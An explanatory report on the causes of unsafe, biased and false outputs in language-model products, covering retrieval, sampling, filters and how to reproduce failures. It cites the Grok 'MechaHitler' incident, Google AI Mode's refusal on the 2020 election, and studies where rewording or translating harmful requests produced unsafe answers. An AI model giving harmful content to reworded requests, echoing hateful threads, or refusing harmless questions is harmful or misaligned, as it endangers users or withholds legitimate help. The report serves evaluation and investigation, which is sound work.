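# Causes of unsafe and biased outputs in products built on language models

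## How a product built on a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Companies combine these models with other software to make products such as chatbots, customer-service assistants and AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure that the summaries reach more than 2 billion people, many of whom may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading.

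Products built on language models sometimes give false, dangerous or prejudiced answers. Finding out why means checking three possible causes. The wording of a request can change the answer. A search step can pass on bad or one-sided sources. The model generates its answer word by word, with nothing built in to stop a bad one. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the product turns a question into an answer.

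### Unsafe, biased and merely wrong

An output is unsafe if someone who relies on it or uses it could come to harm or harm others. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes an AI Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal, a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and potentially very dangerous, and Google replied that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots.

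That advice was both false and unsafe, but outputs are often only one of the two. A wrong date for a medieval battle hurts nobody, and accurate instructions can be unsafe. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on, and that its complaints included instructions for making deepfakes as well as inaccurate information. Google disputes Common Sense Media's report too. A response that gives usable harmful content instead of declining is usually called unsafe compliance. The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction between false and unsafe outputs in a draft list of generative AI risks, which has separate entries for "confabulation" and "dangerous or violent recommendations".

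The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* defines bias as "the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives, or outcomes over others". One of its examples is a model that treats identical text differently depending on the perceived race of the author. Undermarking one essay is an error, but a model is biased if it undermarks the same essay more often when the name at the top suggests a Black author, even though each mark might look defensible by itself. A single output can therefore show an error, and often a danger, but establishing bias usually requires comparing several outputs.

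### From the question to the model's input

In a guide for website owners, Google uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The same query can illustrate how a search assistant produces an answer. Companies publish only parts of their designs, so any account of the steps has to combine company documents with outside research, and the details will differ between products.

The operator of a product usually places instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message in the model's input. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the apps for its model Claude start every conversation with a system prompt, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes a version for chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with it turned on. Its updates to the apps' prompts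 also do not apply to the interface that programmers use, so investigating a bad answer from the app by querying the model through that interface amounts to testing a different product.

The user prompt comes next, which in this example is the question about the lawn. In a search engine, software first decides whether to generate an answer at all. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), summaries appear where they add something to ordinary results and where confidence in their quality is high, and they are designed to avoid highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. The exact criteria are not public. Xu and colleagues estimated their effect by sending Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, 9.5% of the others, and 13.7% overall. The two groups contained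 different queries, so some of the gap may come from what people ask about rather than how they phrase it. Even so, someone who types a full question about weeds is probably much more likely to get a machine-written answer than someone who types "lawn weeds".

The assistant then searches for documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe how this typically works. Software splits a collection of documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the query in the same way and fetches the chunks whose vectors match best. Google uses its existing search index and ranking systems to find documents, and adds a step it calls query fan-out,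 in which the model generates several related queries that run at the same time. For the lawn, Google suggests that the model might search separately for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds from growing.

The user asked none of those three questions, but the pages retrieved for them shape the answer. Users also can't tell what the model received by looking at the ordinary results page. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains AI Overviews cited did not appear in the first page of results for the same query.

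The software now inserts the retrieved passages into the prompt. The model's input is then one long text containing the operator's instructions, the question about weeds and extracts from several websites. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues point out in *The Price of Intelligence* that current models do not rigorously separate instructions from data in such a text.

### Generating the answer token by token

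A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software selects one, appends it to the input, and repeats the cycle. Raschka explains in *autoregressive text generation* that this process is called autoregressive because the tokens from earlier rounds become part of the context for the next prediction.

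Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics. Write x for the whole input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Then

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of each token's probability given the input and all earlier tokens. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36. This rule comes from ordinary probability theory and holds for any text, true or false. The model estimates each token's probability based on what it has learned from a very large body of writing.

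Long answers therefore seldom repeat word for word. If each token in a 300-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting exactly that answer again would be about two in a hundred trillion.

How the software selects each token also matters. It can always take the most probable one, a method known as greedy decoding. According to Russinovich and colleagues, products seldom do this. They sample, which means drawing a token at random in accordance with the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the software divides the scores by τ before it converts them into probabilities:

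P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that the answer about the lawn has reached "Treat the weeds with" and that only three tokens are in the running (a real vocabulary has tens of thousands). With invented scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out as follows.

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
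| herbicide | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| vinegar | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| petrol | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature never changes the ranking, but it takes the dangerous suggestion from rare to nearly one answer in five. At τ = 1, a tester who runs the question ten times still has a 39% chance of never seeing "petrol". A few reruns without it are therefore weak evidence that a reported answer was fabricated or that someone has since fixed the fault.

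As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. This makes the output much more repeatable but no more truthful. It also does not guarantee the most probable answer overall. Baptista and colleagues note that choosing a likely token early on can rule out a more probable sequence that begins with a less likely token.

### What "no built-in stopping point" means

A model's vocabulary includes an end token, a special token that ends the answer when it is selected. According to Raschka, the surrounding software can also end the answer in two ways. It can set a maximum length, or it can set a "stop string", a piece of text that ends generation whenever it appears.

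However, the model predicts the end token just as it predicts any other token. Training teaches the model to use it to mark completion, but this training can go wrong. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews work on translation models that stop too early and on image-captioning models that continue after covering everything relevant. In experiments reported in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a flawed training set-up reduced the probability of one small model's usual end token from roughly 0.8 to near zero. The model often reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem early and then repeated itself, in many cases up to the length limit.

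Nothing in the generation procedure stops an answer because its content is false or harmful. Once the answer about the lawn contains "Treat the weeds with petrol", the model computes what is likely to come next. The basic procedure has no step that goes back and removes "petrol".

Training can make such a sentence much less likely and a refusal, which is also a sequence of predicted tokens, more likely. Google says it rewards the model behind AI Mode, its conversational search product, for statements that are more likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. This kind of training changes the probabilities at each step, but the model still produces its answer by predicting one token at a time.

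Reasoning models generate intermediate text before the final answer, and in that text they can correct a bad first attempt. The revision also consists of predicted tokens, and the model may not produce one. Baptista and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning measurably improves answers in some settings, but they also show its limits in a small model with 3 billion parameters. The model gave the correct one-word answer to a logic puzzle, but when asked to explain it, produced an argument that contained mathematical errors.

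### Between the model and the screen

Many products can stop a harmful answer with an output filter, which is a separate program from the language model. The filter may block a suspect answer or, as *AI Insights* describes, send it to a human reviewer.

Most existing filters judge complete answers, according to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). The operator must then either hold the text back, which makes users wait, or show it as it arrives and withdraw it after people may have read it. A filter can instead run alongside generation and stop the answer midway, but it must then judge unfinished text. "Treat the weeds with" is harmless, but the next word may determine whether the answer is. Kavumba and Wataoka (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a filter to forecast whether an unfinished answer will turn harmful. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with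 the share of alarms that were justified, was 88.2 out of 100 on users' prompts and 81.9 on answers in progress, slightly better than a competing filter's 86.7 and 80.4. Both filters performed worse on answers than on prompts.

Output that passes the filter goes to the display, which can also mislead an investigator. Google's page hides the rest of a long Overview behind a "Show more" button, which Xu and colleagues had to program their software to click. A genuine screenshot of the collapsed version may leave out a warning or a qualification further down. It is unclear whether that happened in the cases The Guardian reported.

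### Where the three causes enter

The wording of a user's prompt affects whether a summary appears, which searches the assistant runs and what the model predicts. Google acknowledges that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may produce different responses, and its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, advises people to ask several versions of a question.

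The product retrieves sources at the search step. Those pages may be wrong or one-sided, or the web may hold little reliable material on the question. A model can also misread a good page. When Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims, the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, and the quality of a source had little bearing on whether the claim matched it. A bad answer may therefore be the search assistant's fault even if it cites a reputable page.

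In the last step, the model generates the answer word by word. It may fail to produce the token that ends the answer, or it may build on an early mistake. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model that begins its reply to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and then invents a justification.

These causes are hard to separate because each affects the next. Rewording the question about the lawn changes the searches, which change the pages retrieved, which change the probability of every token. If an investigator rewords a question and gets a safer answer, the different pages may have caused the change, rather than the model's response to the wording. To find out, the investigator has to vary the wording and the pages separately, keeping the other fixed each time. Both tests require a record of the input and output, which outsiders often lack. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of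 AI-Generated Health Information*, observes that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform. An investigation therefore begins by saving the output and trying to reproduce it before debating its cause.

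## Recording and reproducing a bad output

A bad output shows what one version of a product did with one input at one moment. If the operator changes the product before anyone records those conditions, some of them may be impossible to recover.

### What to save first

The record should cover everything that could have affected the output, including things that look irrelevant.

| Record | What it should include |
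|---|---|
| Input | The user's exact message, the system prompt and any text that other software added |
| Earlier turns | Every previous message in the conversation or thread |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the model received, in order, as well as the links |
| Product and model | The app or interface, and the exact version of the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and the limit on length |
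| Output | The full text, with every collapsed part opened, and its citations |
| Circumstances | Time and time zone, country, language, and whether the user had signed in |

The operator can log all of this, but a member of the public can usually record only the question, the visible answer with its links, and the circumstances.

Settings that seem trivial belong in the record too. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, lists the software versions, the graphics chip, the number of requests the chip processed at once and the random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a sequence of random draws, so with the same seed the software should in principle draw the same tokens again.

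A screenshot captures very little of the information needed to reproduce a bad output. In July 2025 the blogger thezvi warned in *No, Grok, No* that messages to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, can contain invisible instructions. A genuine screenshot of a reply may therefore leave out the text that prompted it.

### How many times to run it again

With the record saved, the investigator runs the same input again. If the product gives the bad answer with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

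1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs on average once in 100 runs, p is 0.01. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in n runs, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, which is about 298.07, so the investigator needs 299 runs.

| Failure rate | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 5 |
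| 1 in 10 | 34.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 2,995 |

For rare failures, the number of runs is close to three divided by the failure rate.

After 299 runs without a failure, an investigator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but it could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a product that answers a million such questions a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The runs also have to be independent. If the product stores an answer and serves it again, 299 requests may amount to a single run.

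Repeated runs also show the noise floor, which is how often the outcome changes when someone runs the same input again. A request that fails 10% of the time will give different outcomes in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An investigator who tries the original wording once and a new wording once may therefore see a difference that has nothing to do with the wording. Even 100 runs of each can mislead. If the original fails ten times and the new version four times, the difference may still be chance, because a gap at least that large would turn up more than one time in ten if the wording had no effect.

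The noise floor depends on the set-up, so investigators have to measure it each time. One study of how wording affects refusals found a noise floor of zero.

### How much refusals vary by chance

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, between 18% and 28% of requests produced responses with different labels.

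Those figures mix the effects of seed and temperature, so they overstate the noise in a product that keeps its temperature fixed. Changing only the seed produced different labels for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests at a temperature of 1, and for 4.9% to 12.0% at a temperature of 0.

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical text on all five runs for only 17.6% of requests. According to Larsen, the likely cause is rounding in the graphics chips, which can differ slightly when a chip processes many requests together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks.

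The judge was also inconsistent. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at a temperature of 0, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. Larsen had left the judge's temperature at its default of 1, which probably contributed. An investigator who uses a model to score outputs should therefore run the judge several times on the same saved text.

Stability also varied greatly between requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. By that measure, 89.3% of copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. So a noise floor measured on one kind of request may be badly wrong for another.

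Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for testing a model's safety. Three runs are often enough to find out what a model usually does. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, the most common label in three runs matched the most common label in all five 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single run. The five runs include the three, which inflates the agreement. But three runs will almost always miss a failure that happens once in 100 runs, and even Larsen's 20 runs would miss it 82% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 runs.

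The models were small and had no system prompt, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial products. Even so, the percentages make it hard to defend a conclusion based on one rerun.

### Grok on 8 July 2025

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted many antisemitic replies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user asking which historical figure would best deal with a supposed problem, to which Grok answered Adolf Hitler. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

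xAI later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input added a set of outdated instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and xAI switched the bot off that afternoon.

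The website *groks instructies*, which reproduces the whole statement, lists 11 added instructions. To find the ones responsible, xAI used ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of an input or system to see whether the output changes. It blamed three instructions:

- to speak bluntly, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct"
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
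- to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. Their effect depended on the rest of the input, including earlier posts in the thread. An instruction to match the tone of a post, harmless under a question about gardening, becomes dangerous under a racist rant. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts, including hate speech, when it should have refused. An investigator who saved only the last question in a thread might never have reproduced the reply.

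xAI deleted the added instructions and then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. This is a good test, because it keeps the rest of the conversation in place. However, the statement gives no number of runs, no failure rates and no separate results for the three lines. Without these, nobody else can judge how much each line contributed. Removing lines one at a time can also miss instructions that only cause harm together, which investigators can detect only by varying several causes in the same experiment.

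xAI also claimed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that the incident affected no other service using its models. There is some support for this. The blogger thezvi noted that, by all reports, the private version of Grok had behaved normally while the public one had not. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from what surrounded it.

But ablation with a single model cannot rule out the model itself as a cause. It can show that the bad replies stop when the instructions are removed, but another model might have refused the same instructions. xAI could have tested this by giving the instructions and threads to other companies' models, but it mentioned no such test in its statement. The update may well have triggered the incident while Grok's training made the model unusually susceptible to those instructions.

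Grok posted its output in public, so outsiders could date and count the posts until X deleted them. They could also read the system prompt that xAI published on the code-sharing site GitHub. After the incident, people noticed that xAI had deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and some concluded that this line was the cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, doubted this and thought a change in training was more likely.

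The deleted line is not among the 11 instructions xAI later listed. If xAI's account is right, people looking for the cause in the published prompt were examining the wrong text. They could not test Messing's theory either, because there is little public information about Grok's training data or alignment methods, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out.

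Outsiders also could not determine how far users were to blame. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated it, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xai apologizes for groks extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting. Both accounts could be partly right, because instructions to be blunt and engaging might produce offensive replies even in a harmless thread.

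Asking a chatbot why it gave a bad answer produces another generated answer, which needs the same checking as the first. Czopek records that a post from Grok's account blamed "an earlier model iteration", which conflicts with xAI's claim that the model was not at fault.

The chance to retest also ended soon afterwards, when Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. The new model produced "MechaHitler" too, but for a different reason. Willison, a software developer, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and picked up the meme. Someone who mistook this for the earlier fault would have looked for bad instructions rather than checking the search results.

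### AI Mode and the 2020 election

In late October 2026, users in the United States found that Google's AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election and instead directed them to official sources, such as the Federal Election Commission. Outsiders could not see the product's instructions or code, but they could run comparisons.

Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, reports that the writer Charles C. Mann asked AI Mode who won the 2020 and 2024 elections, roughly a minute apart, in questions that differed by a single digit. AI Mode named Donald Trump as the 2024 winner but declined to answer for 2020. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, put the 2020 question to Google's separate Gemini app, which correctly named Joe Biden.

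Reporters also used VPNs, services that make a computer appear to be somewhere else. Molloy (2026) reports in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that Ars Technica got direct answers through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. Sarah Fielding of Fast Company, writing from the UK, got Biden's name until she switched her VPN to the United States. Her comparison is especially useful because the same person saw the answer change with the apparent location.

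Together these tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the refusal, which depended on the year, the product and the country. The tests cannot show why it happened, because a block on the topic, a failed search or a faulty check could each have produced the same refusal.

Google said there had been a "technical gap". Its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. The 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races had caused problems, which would explain why questions about 2016 and 2024 worked. Molloy's best guess was that the check failed and the product then declined to answer, which would be a reasonable precaution.

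The explanation does not account for the difference between countries. In September, Richardson (2026) had announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google would highlight official resources in Search, including in AI Mode. A feature built for American voters might explain both the difference between countries and the referral to official sources, but Google has not said that it does. Some users, including the writer Zeke Hausfather, concluded that Google had blocked the answer deliberately. The evidence available to outsiders neither confirms this nor rules it out.

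Australia's ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, described political searches on Google that returned only a message that no AI Overview was available. Users could not tell from the message whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or had chosen not to answer.

### When the output does not come back

By 6:35 p.m. Eastern time on 28 October, about 19 hours after the first screenshot, AI Mode was naming Biden again when Molloy tried it. Bickerton reported normal answers the next morning. Anyone who started testing then could have run the question 299 times without a refusal and wrongly concluded that the reports were false. Clean runs are evidence against a report only if the product hasn't changed since it produced the output. An operator can rerun the saved version, while an outsider can save a few other questions and answers from the same day and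 ask those questions again later. A sudden change in several answers suggests that the product has changed.

The screenshot may also be fake, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. Mann had trouble believing the election screenshots until he reproduced the result himself. Matching results from people working separately are much stronger evidence than one widely shared image.

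Finally, a tester may fail to reproduce a bad output because the product gave a different answer this time. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the US government's America.gov chatbot answered some users' questions about the 2020 election and refused others. Two testers could have accurately described what they saw and still disagreed about whether the chatbot worked.

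## Testing whether the wording changed what the model refused

Rerunning an input shows how often that exact input fails. The next test changes the wording, language or format of the request but not what it asks for. If the outcome changes more often between wordings than between reruns, the wording is part of the cause.

### Why wording matters at all

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests. The examples cover only a small fraction of the ways people might ask for something, so the model has to generalise from them. It may learn to refuse based on features unrelated to harm.

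In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers extracted the harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as a mention of an ordinary event or a plea for help. Models trained on the full requests also refused some of these harmless parts, but they refused less often as the researchers reworded the parts to be less like the training requests. So a model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles the training examples. By the same logic, it may answer a harmful request that is worded differently from them.

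Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models. As a control, they replaced an unimportant word instead, which changed the rate by no more than 2 points, so editing alone does not explain the drop. The words that mattered differed from model to model. The largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters.

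### 370 harmful requests in five forms

In August 2026, a larger study, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues), tested whether wording also affects responses to harmful requests. It took 370 requests from public test sets, covering physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence, and put each into five forms: the standard English wording, a machine paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek received all 1,850 prompts with the same system prompt and a temperature of 0.

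Earlier studies often asked the model under test to reword the prompts, so the results depended on its skill at rewording as well as its safety. Zhou and colleagues prepared every prompt in advance, so all five models received the same text.

Claude, which was not one of the models under test, judged whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it contained usable harmful content. A person then labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's labels. On harmful content, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

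A second model, GPT-4o, rejudged 250 responses and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them. This sounds more impressive than it is. Both judges labelled more than nine in ten responses safe, so they would have agreed about 85.3% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

(0.952 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.67

The researchers also measured the noise floor, which is how often a response changes from safe to unsafe when the request stays the same. They ran the standard form of each request five times on two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No safe response became unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording. Larsen found a higher rate of change in four small models at the same temperature, but also counted changes between partial and full compliance.

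The table shows the results as percentages. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless requests.

| Model | Unsafe in the standard form | Unsafe in the worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Safe in the standard form, unsafe in another | Harmless, refused only when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
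| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the standard one, only six showed a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and in most of those the rewording made the model safer. The one clear increase in unsafe responses was in GPT-4o-mini, where one form changed 24 responses from safe to unsafe and 2 from unsafe to safe. Many comparisons relied on only a few dozen requests whose outcome changed, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

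Yet every model failed on some requests that it had handled safely in the standard form. The share ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

### Why averages hide this

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 55 of the 370 requests (14.9%) in their standard form, and to 53, 29, 27 and 24 of them in the other four forms. The average rate of unsafe answers across all five forms was 10.2%, so rewording seems to have made the model safer.

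The standard form produced unsafe answers to 55 requests. Another 48 requests got a safe answer in the standard form but an unsafe one in at least one other form, so testing only the standard form would have missed them. In total, 103 requests (27.8%) got at least one unsafe answer. The average is lower because it counts answers rather than requests, and 188 of the 1,850 answers (10.2%) were unsafe.

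Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If a new wording makes ten unsafe responses safe and ten safe responses unsafe, the overall rate of unsafe responses stays the same even though twenty responses changed.

The figure of 27.8% needs some care, because more attempts will find more failures even when wording has no effect. Suppose that every request failed on 3% of runs, whatever the wording. The chance that a request would be safe in the standard form and unsafe in at least one of four others would be

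0.97 × (1 − 0.97⁴) ≈ 11%

That is close to the 13.0% observed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because their noise floor was zero. The researchers did not measure the noise floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so chance may account for part of its gap, the largest in the study.

Changes in meaning explain much less. Claude judged that 92% to 94% of the prompts in three of the reworded forms kept the original intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did. Leaving out the prompts whose meaning had changed lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%. However, Claude also scored safety, so its errors on meaning and safety may be correlated.

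The five forms are also less varied than they look, since three of the four rewordings relied on the same machine-translation tools. On average, testing three forms found 85% of the unsafe requests found by testing all five. Three forms may find a smaller share of all the failures that exist, because nobody knows how many more failures additional forms would reveal.

The models are no longer current either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles difficult harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate and rarely refuses harmless ones. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording, but both companies' results are averages, which can't show whether a model treats the same request the same way when it is worded differently.

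### Rewording harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of model refusals, gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts got an answer in the standard form but a refusal in at least one other form. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new unsafe answers to harmful requests.

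So rewording makes the outcome less predictable in both directions, rather than simply weakening a model's safety training. The comparison is rough, because the harmless and harmful requests covered different topics and the researchers measured the noise floor only on the harmful ones.

### Two other studies of unstable refusals

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (January 2026), Heverin took 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, produced 25 variants of each, and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But GPT-4o partially or fully answered at least one variant for 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

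GPT-4o failed to refuse 71 variants, which came from only 18 of the 65 requests. If each variant had independently had the same 4.4% chance of failure, GPT-4o would have failed at least once on about two-thirds of the requests. The content of the request mattered much more than its wording. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of variants for one type of content, while neither model failed on any variant for another type.

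Heverin's results are weaker evidence about wording than they appear. The study doesn't describe checking that the variants kept their meaning or rerunning the original requests to measure noise. Larsen's reruns of identical requests produced mixed labels nearly as often, though with smaller models and varied temperatures. Some of Heverin's failures might therefore have appeared without rewording.

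*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested nine models on harmless requests instead, using about 10,000 prompts that consisted of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of the prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%, so an ordinary over-refusal score would rate the two models as nearly equal.

The researchers then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They scored each comparison on how differently the model processed the two texts, and called a refusal confused if its average score reached 0.75. By this measure, 204 of Mistral's 499 refusals (40.88%) were confused, compared with 2 of Qwen's 500 (0.40%).

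That hundredfold difference depends heavily on the cut-off. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, so many of Mistral's refusals probably scored close to it. The labels were also crude, because the researchers identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can appear in a helpful answer. Their automatic check for similar meaning was fairly loose, so some of the paraphrases may have been different requests.

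All three studies suggest that an overall refusal rate does little to predict whether a model will refuse an individual request. Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that wording itself affects refusal, because only they both checked whether the reworded requests kept their meaning and measured noise.

### How to run the test

An investigator can apply the same approach to a single reported failure.

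1. Keep everything except the wording fixed, including the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and earlier messages. In a search product, supply the same retrieved pages each time.
2. Write several variants that differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and, where relevant, language. Include one that changes only an unimportant word, as Zhang and colleagues did.
3. Ask someone who has not seen the outputs whether each variant still requests the same thing, and discard any that do not.
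4. Run the original and every variant the same number of times. The failure rate determines how many runs this takes.
5. Score all the responses by one rule, without showing the judge which variant produced which response.
6. Count changes in both directions, from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe. Do the same for a set of similar but harmless requests, counting new refusals and new answers.

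*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that across 13 models, changing the system prompt reliably changed how readily a model refused, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it told safe requests from unsafe ones. Trying the original wording in an app and the new wording through the API would therefore mix the effect of the wording with the effect of any difference in system prompt.

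"How do I terminate a Python process?" is a good variant of the Python question because it keeps the meaning. "How do I stop a Python program that has frozen?" is a poor one because the original does not mention freezing. If the model refuses the original on 18 of 20 runs and the first variant on 1 of 20, the wording almost certainly matters. If it refuses both about equally often, the cause is probably something other than the wording.

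With a larger set of requests, the test uses only those whose outcome changed. If wording had no effect, a change from refusing to answering would be as likely as the reverse. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would then occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. A split at least as uneven as GPT-4o-mini's 24 to 2 would occur about once in 95,000 trials. Wording may still matter when the split is even, because it may lead the model to refuse some requests and answer others. To rule that out, the investigator has to compare the number of changes with the number that occur when the original wording is rerun.

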